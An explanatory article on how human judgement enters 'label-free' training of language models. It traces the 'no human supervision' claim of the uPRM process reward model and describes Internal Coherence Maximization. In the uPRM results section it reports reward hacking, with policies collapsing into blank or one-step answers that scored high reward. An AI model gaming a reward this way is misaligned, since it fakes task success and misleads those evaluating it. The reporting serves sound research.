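# Direct, indirect and laundered human supervision in claims of label-free training

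## How human judgement reaches a model trained without labels

Label-free training methods improve language models without human-made labels. A label is anything a person attaches to an example so that a model can learn from it, such as a correct answer, a rating, or a mark for right or wrong. Labels cost money, and few people can check the hardest work, such as long mathematical arguments, so researchers look for training signals that need no labeller. Their papers often make label-free claims, with phrases such as "no human supervision", "unsupervised" or "without ground truth" (ground truth means the answers treated as correct). These claims are hard to judge because a language model usually goes through several rounds of training before anyone applies a label-free method to it, and people put something different into each round.

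### What people supply at each stage

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). People wrote this text, mostly for other people to read. The resulting base model continues text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a large base model that receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and scraps of web-page dates.

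Instruction tuning turns the base model into one that answers requests. The training rule stays the same, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. Human writers used to supply those answers. According to Lambert's chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* in the same book, answers written by stronger models have largely replaced human ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A model whose outputs or scores are used to train another model is called a teacher, and the practice is called distillation.

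Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. They usually model the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once trained on human comparisons, the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read. Some reward models, called process reward models, score each step of a solution and not only its final answer.

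A judge is any model that scores or compares outputs. A general-purpose language model can serve as one if a developer writes suitable instructions. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one verdict from a leading model costs less than a cent. But people still supply the instructions. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, a model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better, and those picks replace human comparisons. People have usually shaped the judge as well, since most judges are instruction-tuned models.

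In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. Each problem comes with a stored correct answer or a set of tests, and a short program checks the model's output against it. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. Training then makes that answer more or less likely in proportion to (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) ÷ (the group's standard deviation). People supply the problems, the correct answers or tests, and the rules for deciding when two answers match.

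The answer key affects this procedure only through the reward rᵢ, and many label-free methods replace only that reward. The best-known replacement is the majority-vote reward, which Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *JURY-RL*. The program finds the answer that the model gives most often and gives a reward of 1 to every response that agrees with it, without consulting a key. The problems, the starting model and the rules for matching answers can all stay the same.

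### Direct, indirect and laundered supervision

Direct supervision is human judgement collected for the training being reported, such as new labels, preferences or demonstrations. Indirect supervision is existing human judgement that the method uses as data: answer keys, written principles, or a labelled validation set (examples held back to check a model during development). Laundered supervision is human judgement that reaches the method only through another model's weights or outputs, so no label appears in the method's data. "Laundered" describes the route and doesn't imply intent to deceive; the neutral word is "inherited".

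A single human judgement can reach a model directly, indirectly or in laundered form. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, includes an example problem in which a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), which expands to 5x = 6x − 14 and gives x = 14. Suppose the model writes 5x = 6x − 7 instead, and a person marks that step wrong.

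OpenAI commissioned marks of this kind in bulk. Its labellers called each step positive, negative or neutral, and after quality checks the dataset, PRM800K, held about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on them. In that work the mark is direct supervision. (Even here it is not one person's unaided opinion. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers admitted only those who agreed with their own marks at least 75% of the time on a screening test.)

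OpenAI then released the dataset. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it to train their own process reward model, starting from an instruction-tuned mathematics model made by their employer, Alibaba. They reused the existing human marks and asked nobody to mark steps for this training, which makes the supervision indirect.

Training on the file also moves the mark into the weights. If the first wrong step in a solution is step j, the standard objective, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write it, is to raise

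log p(step j is wrong) + Σ log p(step t is right), summed over all steps t before j.

The resulting reward model will tend to give low scores to similar slips in solutions that no labeller ever saw. Suppose another team uses its scores to train a new model. The supervision is then laundered, because the scores derive from human marks but the team's data contain only problems, solutions and numbers. Lightman and colleagues did much the same within their own paper. Human marking was too expensive for the many comparisons they wanted to run, so they used their large reward model to grade solutions for training a series of small ones, and called the result synthetic supervision. The person's verdict on 5x = 6x − 7 is the same whether the supervision is direct, indirect or laundered. The category depends on how that verdict reaches the model, and one training run can easily contain all three.

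These are working definitions, and published schemes classify methods differently. For example, Lightman and colleagues write that supervision by final answer can come "without humans", since a program checks the answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, rank methods on five levels by how much people must keep providing during training. They put answer keys in the level that relies most on people, beside individual preferences, because somebody must supply an answer to every new problem. Under the definitions above, a ready-made key is indirect supervision, and one commissioned for the training is direct.

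Some classifications count rewards from an external judge as label-free. Chen and colleagues do so because nobody annotates anything. They divide label-free rewards into those from inside the model and those from an external judge, and put reference answers written by a teacher in the second group. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly divides rewards into intrinsic and external, all supposedly obtained "without relying on human efforts". For process reward models, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of step labels: human annotation, automated judging, and estimates from rollouts. In a rollout estimate, the model finishes a partial solution many times, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. No person marks the step, but somebody had to supply that answer. Sorting by the mechanism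 that produces a score helps an engineer choose a method, but it leaves open where the standard behind the score came from, which the terms direct, indirect and laundered describe.

### Where judgement can enter

Human judgement can enter a training project at seven places, and a method that closes one of them may leave the others open.

- Task prompts. Somebody writes or selects the problems, and so decides what the model practises and whether the problems have clear answers at all.
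- Initialisation, the model from which the reported training starts. The full title of *ScalePRM* (2025) ends with the words "Without Ground Truth". Before the reinforcement learning began, the researchers tuned their model on 113,000 problems with solutions written by a large instruction-tuned teacher, so that it would lay out its steps in a consistent format.
- The reward or judge. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response according to how probable a separate verifier model finds it, averaged over its tokens. Whatever shaped the verifier therefore shapes the reward.
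- Filters, which decide what the model gets to learn from. Moradi, Mudur and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training*, sample up to 16 answers to a question, let a ready-made process reward model pick the best, and train on it if its score clears a threshold. They list the absence of labelled data among the method's advantages.
- Written instructions, including judge prompts, principles and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). One rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reproduces fixes the types of criteria and their weights, and also hands the model a reference answer.
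- The choice of settings and of checkpoint, a checkpoint being a saved version of the model from some point in training. Moradi and colleagues lowered their threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 on the hardest benchmark because the stricter value would have thrown away most of the examples. That reason requires no answer key. Picking whichever threshold gives the highest measured accuracy would require one.
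- Evaluation, where researchers grade the finished model.

Even when a dataset is openly labelled by humans, it is easy to overlook how its examples were selected. In the main phase of collecting PRM800K, labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers didn't match the answer key, because Lightman and colleagues expected to learn most from those. The earlier labels used to train the reward model and the stored answers therefore helped determine which solutions entered the dataset, before people labelled them.

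Human judgement can also enter through evaluation, although evaluating with labels is not training with them. *TTPO* (2026) trains a model on the test problems themselves, using majority votes in place of answers. The researchers use the real answers only to grade the model, so those answers don't affect its weights. On a small model they measured an average score of 45.2, a gain of 7.2 points. Zheng and colleagues paid experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in each of 3,400 solutions, and built a test from the results. Reporting a score on that test does not make a label-free method supervised. But if researchers test twenty checkpoints on it and keep the best, the experts' marks have helped to select the model and become indirect supervision.

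### Pretraining text and the disputed phrase

All three definitions cover judgements and exclude ordinary pretraining text. Someone who marks a model's step wrong is assessing what the model did, usually to change what it does next, whereas someone who posts a proof on a forum is writing for other readers. Pretraining text still matters a good deal, since a model that had never read any mathematics could hardly tell a good step from a bad one, and people disagree on whether it counts as human supervision. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude it, saying that their scheme does not measure how much human knowledge the models, data and tools already contain. It is hard to see why a literal reading of "no human supervision" would exempt it. But if pretraining text counts, no language model trained on human writing could satisfy the phrase, which would then no longer distinguish one method from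 another.

The boundary is also less clear than the forum example suggests. Lightman and colleagues further pretrained their large models on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, and their inventory lists roughly 500 million of those as data on grading critiques. Some base models have also been trained on instruction-style examples before any official instruction tuning. Pretraining data may therefore include assessments of people's work or a model's.

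Authors who make label-free claims are often more specific than their slogans. Gadetsky and colleagues promise "no human supervision" and explain in the same sentence that by supervision they mean marks on steps and checks of final answers. Chen and colleagues use "label-free" to rule out human-provided answers during training, which still allows an outside judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), whose subtitle speaks of alignment "Beyond Human Supervision", trains reward models on labelled easy problems and then uses them to assess solutions to hard problems, without human labels for the hard ones. Read alone, the three slogans could be mistaken for the same claim. Views on label-free training differ over which kinds of human input authors are denying when they write "no human supervision".

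## One claim of "no human supervision" traced to its sources

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky et al., May 2026) states in its abstract that its method "requires no human supervision". The paper is a good test of that phrase because the developers of most of what the method builds on have described how they made their part, so a reader can trace much of the human judgement back to the people who supplied it.

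### From plus and minus marks to a training signal

Gadetsky and colleagues trained their process reward model, uPRM, on a language model's probabilities instead of human labels. The language model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba.

The procedure starts with a solution of T steps and a guess j about which step is the first wrong one. A guess of T + 1 means that the solution has no error. A program writes out the problem and the steps, putting "+" after every step before j and "−" after step j, where the text stops. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reads this text. At each mark the program looks up how probable the model found "+" and "−" at that point, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to 1. The score of the guess is

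S(j) = log p(− after step j) + Σ log p(+ after step t), summed over all steps t before j.

If the guess is "no error", the first term drops out and the sum runs over all the steps. The supervised objective from the previous section is the same, except that its j comes from a human mark and its probabilities come from the reward model itself.

Suppose a solution to the fraction problem from the previous section has three steps: 5x = 2(3x − 7), then the slip 5x = 6x − 7, then x = 7. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after the first step, 0.30 after the second and 0.60 after the third. These numbers are invented, and the third is fairly high because x = 7 does follow from the faulty line. With natural logarithms, the four possible guesses score as follows.

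| Guess | Calculation | Score | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 is wrong | log 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 is the first wrong step | log 0.95 + log 0.70 | −0.41 | 0.67 |
| Step 3 is the first wrong step | log 0.95 + log 0.30 + log 0.40 | −2.17 | 0.11 |
| No error | log 0.95 + log 0.30 + log 0.60 | −1.77 | 0.17 |

The top-scoring guess is step 2, which is correct. Choosing a guess this way needs no training, and Gadetsky and colleagues use the method as their baseline, which they call "LLM-as-a-Judge".

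uPRM differs from the baseline first of all in scoring solutions jointly. The program strings together about 13 solutions, each with its guessed marks, and the joint score is the average of their individual scores. Each solution's probabilities now depend on the solutions and marks that come before it, which act as worked examples. Suppose a second solution contains the same slip. After reading the first solution with correct marks, the model might give "−" a probability of 0.80 at the slip instead of 0.70. The second solution then scores −0.27 and the pair averages −0.34. Bad marks on the first solution would lower its own score and probably the second one's too, so high joint scores tend to go to sets of marks that are consistent with each other.

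To turn these scores into a reward model, the researchers add a small number of trainable weights to the same Qwen model, along with an output layer that estimates whether each step is correct. For each batch of solutions, the model samples a guess for each solution, the program computes the joint score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring guesses more likely. Once trained, uPRM reads solutions one at a time.

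Two additions keep the training from going wrong. One is an entropy term. Entropy, H = −Σ p(j) log p(j), is zero when the model puts all its probability on one guess and highest when it treats all guesses as equally likely. Training maximises

expected joint score + γ × average entropy,

so a larger γ keeps the model from committing itself too early. If the example solution were the only one in its batch, the best distribution would be proportional to exp(S(j)/γ). With γ = 3, the value the researchers chose, that puts 38% on step 2 and spreads the rest over the other guesses.

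The other addition corrects a fault in joint scoring. If every solution in a batch has the same answer, such as "no error" or "the first step is wrong", the model predicts that the pattern will continue, and the joint score rises whatever the solutions contain. To prevent this, each solution gets a weight of 1 + log √(T + 1), where T is its number of steps, and a penalty applies when solutions with either of these two answers make up more than 75% of the batch's total weight. In a batch of four three-step solutions, each weighs 1.69. Three "no error" answers incur no penalty, but a fourth exceeds the limit by 1.69, which lowers the joint score by 1.69 ÷ 4 = 0.42.

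This calculation uses no human marks or answer key. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 chips, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version, so a team that already has a suitable language model and a stock of solutions avoids the whole cost of labelling by using a little more computing.

### How well it works

The most direct test is ProcessBench, in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say there is none. Zheng and colleagues had three experts check each solution, added up to two more if the experts disagreed, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything. One mathematics model approved every correct solution to the school-level GSM8K problems but found the first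 error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 26.8.

The first two rows below are from Gadetsky and colleagues, the last two from Zheng and colleagues.

| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, marks only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
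| 7B model trained on PRM800K's human marks | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

uPRM clearly beats the baseline, and by most on the two harder sets. But the baseline has to answer with a bare "+" or "−". When Zheng and colleagues let the same Qwen model write out a critique before answering, it did better than uPRM on three of the four sets without any further training, and a majority vote over eight critiques did better on all four. The prompts differ, so small gaps mean little. Still, much of what uPRM can do seems to have been in the instruction-tuned model already, and the training mainly made it available in one quick pass.

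Human labels also still help here. The reward model in the last row beats uPRM on every set with half as many parameters, though it starts from a model specialised in mathematics. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* supports this too, reporting a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a reward model trained on pseudo-labels instead of human ones. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may lag behind the best supervised models at locating errors.

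Overlap between training and test problems may slightly inflate uPRM's scores. uPRM trains on solutions from PRM800K, which includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, and ProcessBench draws on the same test set. Zheng and colleagues removed the overlapping problems before training their own reward model, but Gadetsky and colleagues don't mention doing so. The overlap can't explain the main result, since uPRM gained more on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH than on MATH.

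Gadetsky and colleagues argue that the value of a reward model lies in picking good answers and training other models. To test the first use, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight answers to each problem in three benchmarks and let a reward model pick one. On average, 60.1% of the picks were correct with uPRM, compared with 60.0% with a supervised version that had the same starting model, solutions and architecture but learned from the human marks.

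That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8. The test depends little on skill at marking steps. Math-Shepherd, which gets its step labels from rollouts, averages 31.5 on ProcessBench, and the 7B model trained on PRM800K's marks averages 56.5, yet both scored 60.4 here. The comparison also omits simple majority voting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives 87.1% on the full MATH test set for a majority vote over eight answers from the same model, and Gadetsky and colleagues' reward models scored between 86.3% and 87.4% on a 500-problem subset. With up to 256 answers from the weaker Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a search guided by uPRM beat majority voting by 6.9 points, but voting was hard to beat for larger models.

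Gadetsky and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen models, with rewards from uPRM, from the supervised twin, or from an answer key. (They also tried adding the answer key to either reward model for 10% of the data, so those uPRM runs were no longer label-free.) The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 47.3% accuracy over three benchmarks with uPRM, 45.8% with the twin and 43.2% with the answer key.

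The twin was also much easier to exploit through reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task. When trained with the twin, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations into empty or nearly empty answers, such as a blank line, which the twin scored highly. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed their training with uPRM and showed no sign of this. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did start to exploit uPRM after about 100 iterations, by writing one correct opening step and stopping, which earned rewards of up to 0.99.

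To find the cause, the researchers trained another reward model by ordinary supervised learning, using uPRM's marks in place of the human ones. The blank answers disappeared, though the policy now put a whole solution into a single step. So the difference seems to come mainly from the pattern of the marks, not from training uPRM with reinforcement learning. In this setting human marks were a worse training target than a language model's, which counts in the method's favour.

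### Where the human judgement came from

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct computes the training score and supplies nearly all of uPRM's weights, so uPRM inherits most of its human supervision through this model. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team made the model.

Judgement entered the Qwen2.5 models even before instruction tuning, because the base models learned from text that other tuned models had written or selected. The Qwen team used earlier instruction-tuned models to grade candidate pretraining text and to write more of it, particularly on mathematics and code. The team then filtered this synthetic text with two reward models, one general and one mathematical.

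The instruction tuning used over a million examples. The mathematical ones come from the recipe of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who had a model write many solutions to each problem. If the problem had an annotated answer, they kept the solutions that reached it, and a reward model ranked the candidates. For synthetic problems without a reliable answer, they used a weighted majority vote instead. For logical reasoning, the Qwen Team also removed examples with wrong answers or "flawed reasoning processes". More generally, a critic model and a group of scoring agents checked responses, and the team kept only those that all of them rated flawless.

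Two rounds of preference training followed. The first used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It used about 150,000 pairs, which the team sorted by automatic checks and then put through human and automated review. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on preference pairs that both people and automated systems had labelled, following written criteria such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* does not give the share labelled by people, but some of this training is RLHF in the ordinary sense.

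The mathematical reward model was trained differently, which helps Gadetsky and colleagues' case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 version on about 618,000 problems with six responses each, and labelled each response good or bad by checking its final answer. They wanted the model to give feedback on intermediate steps, but they don't mention people labelling those steps.

The other large source of inherited human supervision is the training data. Gadetsky and colleagues remove the human marks from PRM800K but keep the solutions, most of which Lightman and colleagues had selected with the help of earlier human marks. They selected these solutions in ten rounds, and between rounds they retrained the reward model used for selection on the newest marks. Because they were looking for convincing mistakes, only 13.2% of the solutions from these rounds reach the correct answer.

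In the dataset's small first phase, which supplied about 5% of the marks, people also shaped the text of the solutions. Labellers judged several possible next steps, and the solution normally continued from one they had marked positive. If all the options were bad, they could write a step of their own. In the main phase, labelling stopped at the first wrong step, so the labelled part of a faulty solution ends where a person found the error. Gadetsky and colleagues say that they used only the solutions, which leaves open whether they used these shortened versions or the full ones. The shortened versions would reveal little about where the error was, because the reward model processes text from left to right and has no information about whether a step is the last.

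It is hard to say how much the selection matters. A similar selection method made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient when Lightman and colleagues tested it on small supervised models, but nobody has run the equivalent test on uPRM with unselected solutions. The selection does suit the correction against identical answers, because only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, so a batch in which every solution deserves "no error" should be rare. If a strong model had solved a set of easy problems, most of its solutions would deserve that answer, and the correction could penalise the right marks.

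The smaller choices depended on labels to different degrees. The researchers set the entropy weight by watching training curves, without using labels. With γ = 1 the entropy fell almost to zero by step 400, and with γ = 9 the guesses stayed nearly uniform. In preliminary experiments, however, they noticed that the joint score was usually higher for guesses close to the ground truth, an observation that requires the true error positions. To turn step scores into one score for a whole answer, they compared using the last step's score with multiplying all the scores, and chose the last step because it gave slightly higher accuracy on the three benchmarks they report. The two methods' averages never differed by more than a point, so this use of answer keys can't have inflated the results by much.

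Someone also had to decide when a reinforcement learning run had collapsed. For runs that did, the reported accuracy comes from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse. Sudden changes in answer length and reward make a collapse easy to spot without an answer key. But the figures for Qwen2.5-7B under uPRM come from a run that later collapsed, and a team that left the run alone would not have ended up with the same model.

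| Component of uPRM | Human judgement behind it | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer and starting model: pretraining | Tuned models and reward models graded, wrote and filtered text | Laundered | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Scorer and starting model: instruction tuning | Annotated answers and a reward model selected the mathematical solutions | Laundered | Yang, Zhang and colleagues |
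| Scorer and starting model: preference training | People reviewed answer pairs and labelled some of the preferences | Laundered | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Judge's instructions | The researchers wrote rules for giving "+" and "−" | Indirect | Gadetsky and colleagues |
| Training solutions, main phase | An answer key and a reward model trained on human marks selected them | Indirect (key) and laundered (marks) | Lightman and colleagues |
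| Training solutions, first phase | Labellers approved steps and wrote some themselves | Indirect | Lightman and colleagues |
| Joint score and its correction | The researchers compared early scores with true error positions | Indirect, during development | Gadetsky and colleagues |
| Entropy weight | The researchers read training curves | No labels | Gadetsky and colleagues |
| Score for a whole answer | Benchmark accuracy decided between two formulas | Indirect | Gadetsky and colleagues |
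| Checkpoints from collapsed runs | The researchers identified the point of collapse | No labels needed | Gadetsky and colleagues |

Nothing in the table counts as direct supervision, because nobody marked a step, compared two answers or wrote a solution to train uPRM.

### Which version of the claim holds up

Gadetsky and colleagues anticipate the objection about their starting model. They say that its post-training (all training after pretraining) did not use step-level correctness labels, and that their setup is therefore fully unsupervised "with respect to these labels".

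The published recipes are consistent with the part of the claim about post-training. They mention answer keys, preferences and automatic critics, but no dataset of human labels on reasoning steps. They don't quite prove that part of the claim, because the Qwen Team does not explain how it trained the critic model or how it recognised flawed reasoning.

This defence covers only step labels, but the abstract also rules out checks of final answers. Although the uPRM training run contains no such checks, the starting model was trained on mathematical solutions that other people's systems had checked against annotated answers. If the starting model's history matters enough to defend it on step labels, it is hard to see why the defence should leave out the answer keys.

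An answer key is not a substitute for step labels, so the authors are right to distinguish the two. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions whose final answers were correct. Checked answers alone don't show which steps are sound, so uPRM has to get that information from somewhere else. However, human step labels helped to choose the solutions in the training data, so strictly speaking the setup as a whole is not independent even of step labels.

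"Requires no human supervision" is false if it covers everything that went into uPRM, but "requires no new human labels" is accurate. It is also accurate to say that the method starts from an instruction-tuned model and the solutions in PRM800K, and trains a process reward model without reading step marks or final answers. This description is less striking than the abstract, but it still conveys the practical benefit that a team with the same materials would not have to pay anyone to label steps.

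The supervised twin is a matched baseline for this longer claim. It shares uPRM's starting model and solutions, so neither can explain a difference between the two. They differ in both the source of the marks and the training procedure, and the extra run with uPRM's marks separates the effects of these two differences only for reward hacking. The twin has no reported score on ProcessBench, the test where human marks should help most. The nearest substitute is the 7B model from Zheng and colleagues, which differs in size and starting model.

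Comparing the model with its twin also cannot show that human judgement was unnecessary, because both reward models inherit the same preference training, answer-checked mathematics and selected solutions. When they tie, the human step marks have added nothing measurable to that inheritance, which could have contributed a little or nearly everything. To find out which, researchers would have to change the starting model and keep the rest of the method fixed.

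## The view that only human work needed by this training counts

Many developers of label-free methods could accept every row of the table for uPRM and still defend the words "no human supervision", because they take the phrase to describe only the training being reported. On this view, the claim is true if nobody had to label anything for that training. The starting model is treated as equipment, like the chips, and the human work that went into making it doesn't count.

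The simplest reason to accept this view is cost. Alibaba has already paid for the preferences and answer keys used to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and other teams can download the model without paying for them again. But if a method needs labels for a task that nobody has labelled yet, the team using it has to get those labels made. Readers can therefore use a count of new labels to judge what they would need to apply the method to their own task.

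The shared-baseline argument applies the reasoning about uPRM and its supervised counterpart to label-free experiments in general. If two runs start from the same model, the human judgement in that model can't by itself explain a difference between them, so researchers may credit the difference to the part they changed.

The argument with the highest stakes comes from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people can't reliably check. Human labels for such work may do harm as well as cost money. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that models trained on these labels can imitate human mistakes or produce false statements that people rate highly. A method for these tasks has to run where no trustworthy labels exist, and its ability to do so depends little on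 whether somebody once rated a chatbot's answers.

Few authors state this view as a principle, but many write as if they held it. Gadetsky and colleagues defended uPRM by pointing to the one kind of label their training replaced. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ask whether base models have a capacity for moral reasoning that researchers can bring out "without human supervision". They use Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which is also the best case for the view as a whole because it starts from base models and its inventors compared it directly with human labels.

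### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM labels a dataset by searching for the most coherent set of labels according to a language model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Anthropic, uses it to train models on their own labels. Each example is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and its label is True or False.

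Coherence has two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label after reading all the other examples with their labels:

P(D) = Σ log p(label i | example i, all other labelled examples), summed over all examples i.

Logical consistency comes from a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be right. I(D) counts the contradictions under that rule. ICM looks for the labels that maximise

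U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) the reverse of claim 3. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 50, the paper's usual value. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

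| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α · P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row is the sensible one, but the last row scores highest. The first row scores higher than its mirror image because the model's training text includes a good deal about honesty, and higher than the third row because that row mixes two standards, so its labels don't help to predict one another. The last row scores higher still because, after a run of "True" labels, the model predicts another, and the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh that. Wen and colleagues found in practice that plain maximisation left many contradictions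 even with the penalty, so their search also repairs them directly.

The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. At each step the program picks an example, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that the consistency rule links to a labelled one, and gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labelled examples. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries every consistent pair of labels for the two conflicting examples and keeps the best-scoring pair. It always accepts a change that raises the total score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and has fallen to 10 ÷ (1 + 0.99 log n) by step n. For example, it accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth. Accepting lower scores early on helps the search escape a bad start, and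 the program can correct mistakes because it can pick labelled examples again. On average the search needs two to four steps per example.

The finished labels then serve as worked examples in a prompt, or as training data for the same base model.

### Results against human labels

The table shows a Llama base model's accuracy on test questions after it has learned from labels from different sources. The dataset's own labels are gold labels (the official answers), except on Alpaca, where each label is one crowdworker's preference.

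| Task | Dataset's own labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Blog posts: which of two did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Models trained on ICM's labels score within about a point of those trained on gold labels and 2.5 points above those trained on crowdworkers' labels. Tolerance of noisy labels doesn't fully explain the near match with gold labels, because models learned clearly less from labels that Wen and colleagues had randomly altered to be exactly as accurate as ICM's.

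The blog task is a small-scale version of the scalable-oversight problem. Wen and colleagues chose it because language models do it much better than people, not because anyone needs the answers. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time on test pairs and 53.8% of the time on the pairs meant as training examples, so a model trained on their labels would have learned mostly noise. ICM reached about 80% with no human labels. However, most of that accuracy may come from the base model. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 replication by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports about 75% for the base model without further training or examples, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues measured. By either measurement, the model was more accurate than the annotators before ICM began.

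Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant. In the latest version of the paper, they started from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, before any instruction tuning, and gave ICM 5,000 pairs of responses, each with the claim that one response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The responses were too long to all fit into one prompt, so a variant of ICM split the data into parts and relabelled each part with a model fine-tuned on the others. Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

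A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants' answers about the same score on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Its reward model was also weaker than the human-supervised one when both had 5,000 examples. On two hard test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing, the one trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues suspect that production labels are better on crisp reasoning tasks. But 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat 512 human labels by 6%, which matters to a team that can only afford a few hundred human labels.

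The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, from June 2025, made a stronger claim than the latest version does, using a weaker model. Its assistant, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons against a human-supervised counterpart, and its reward model scored 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised one. The latest version replaces "outperform" with "matches" for the assistant, so the 60% figure does not represent the method's current results.

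### What people still supplied

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on models with no instruction tuning, RLHF or other reinforcement learning, except where they note otherwise. ICM therefore avoids most of the laundered supervision that uPRM inherits through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

People did write the task descriptions and the consistency rules. A phrase such as "more helpful and harmless" specifies which concept the model should look for, and ICM can't find a concept that the description doesn't suggest. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. When the prompt asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also expect people to stay involved in practice, for example by writing the principles an assistant should follow and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

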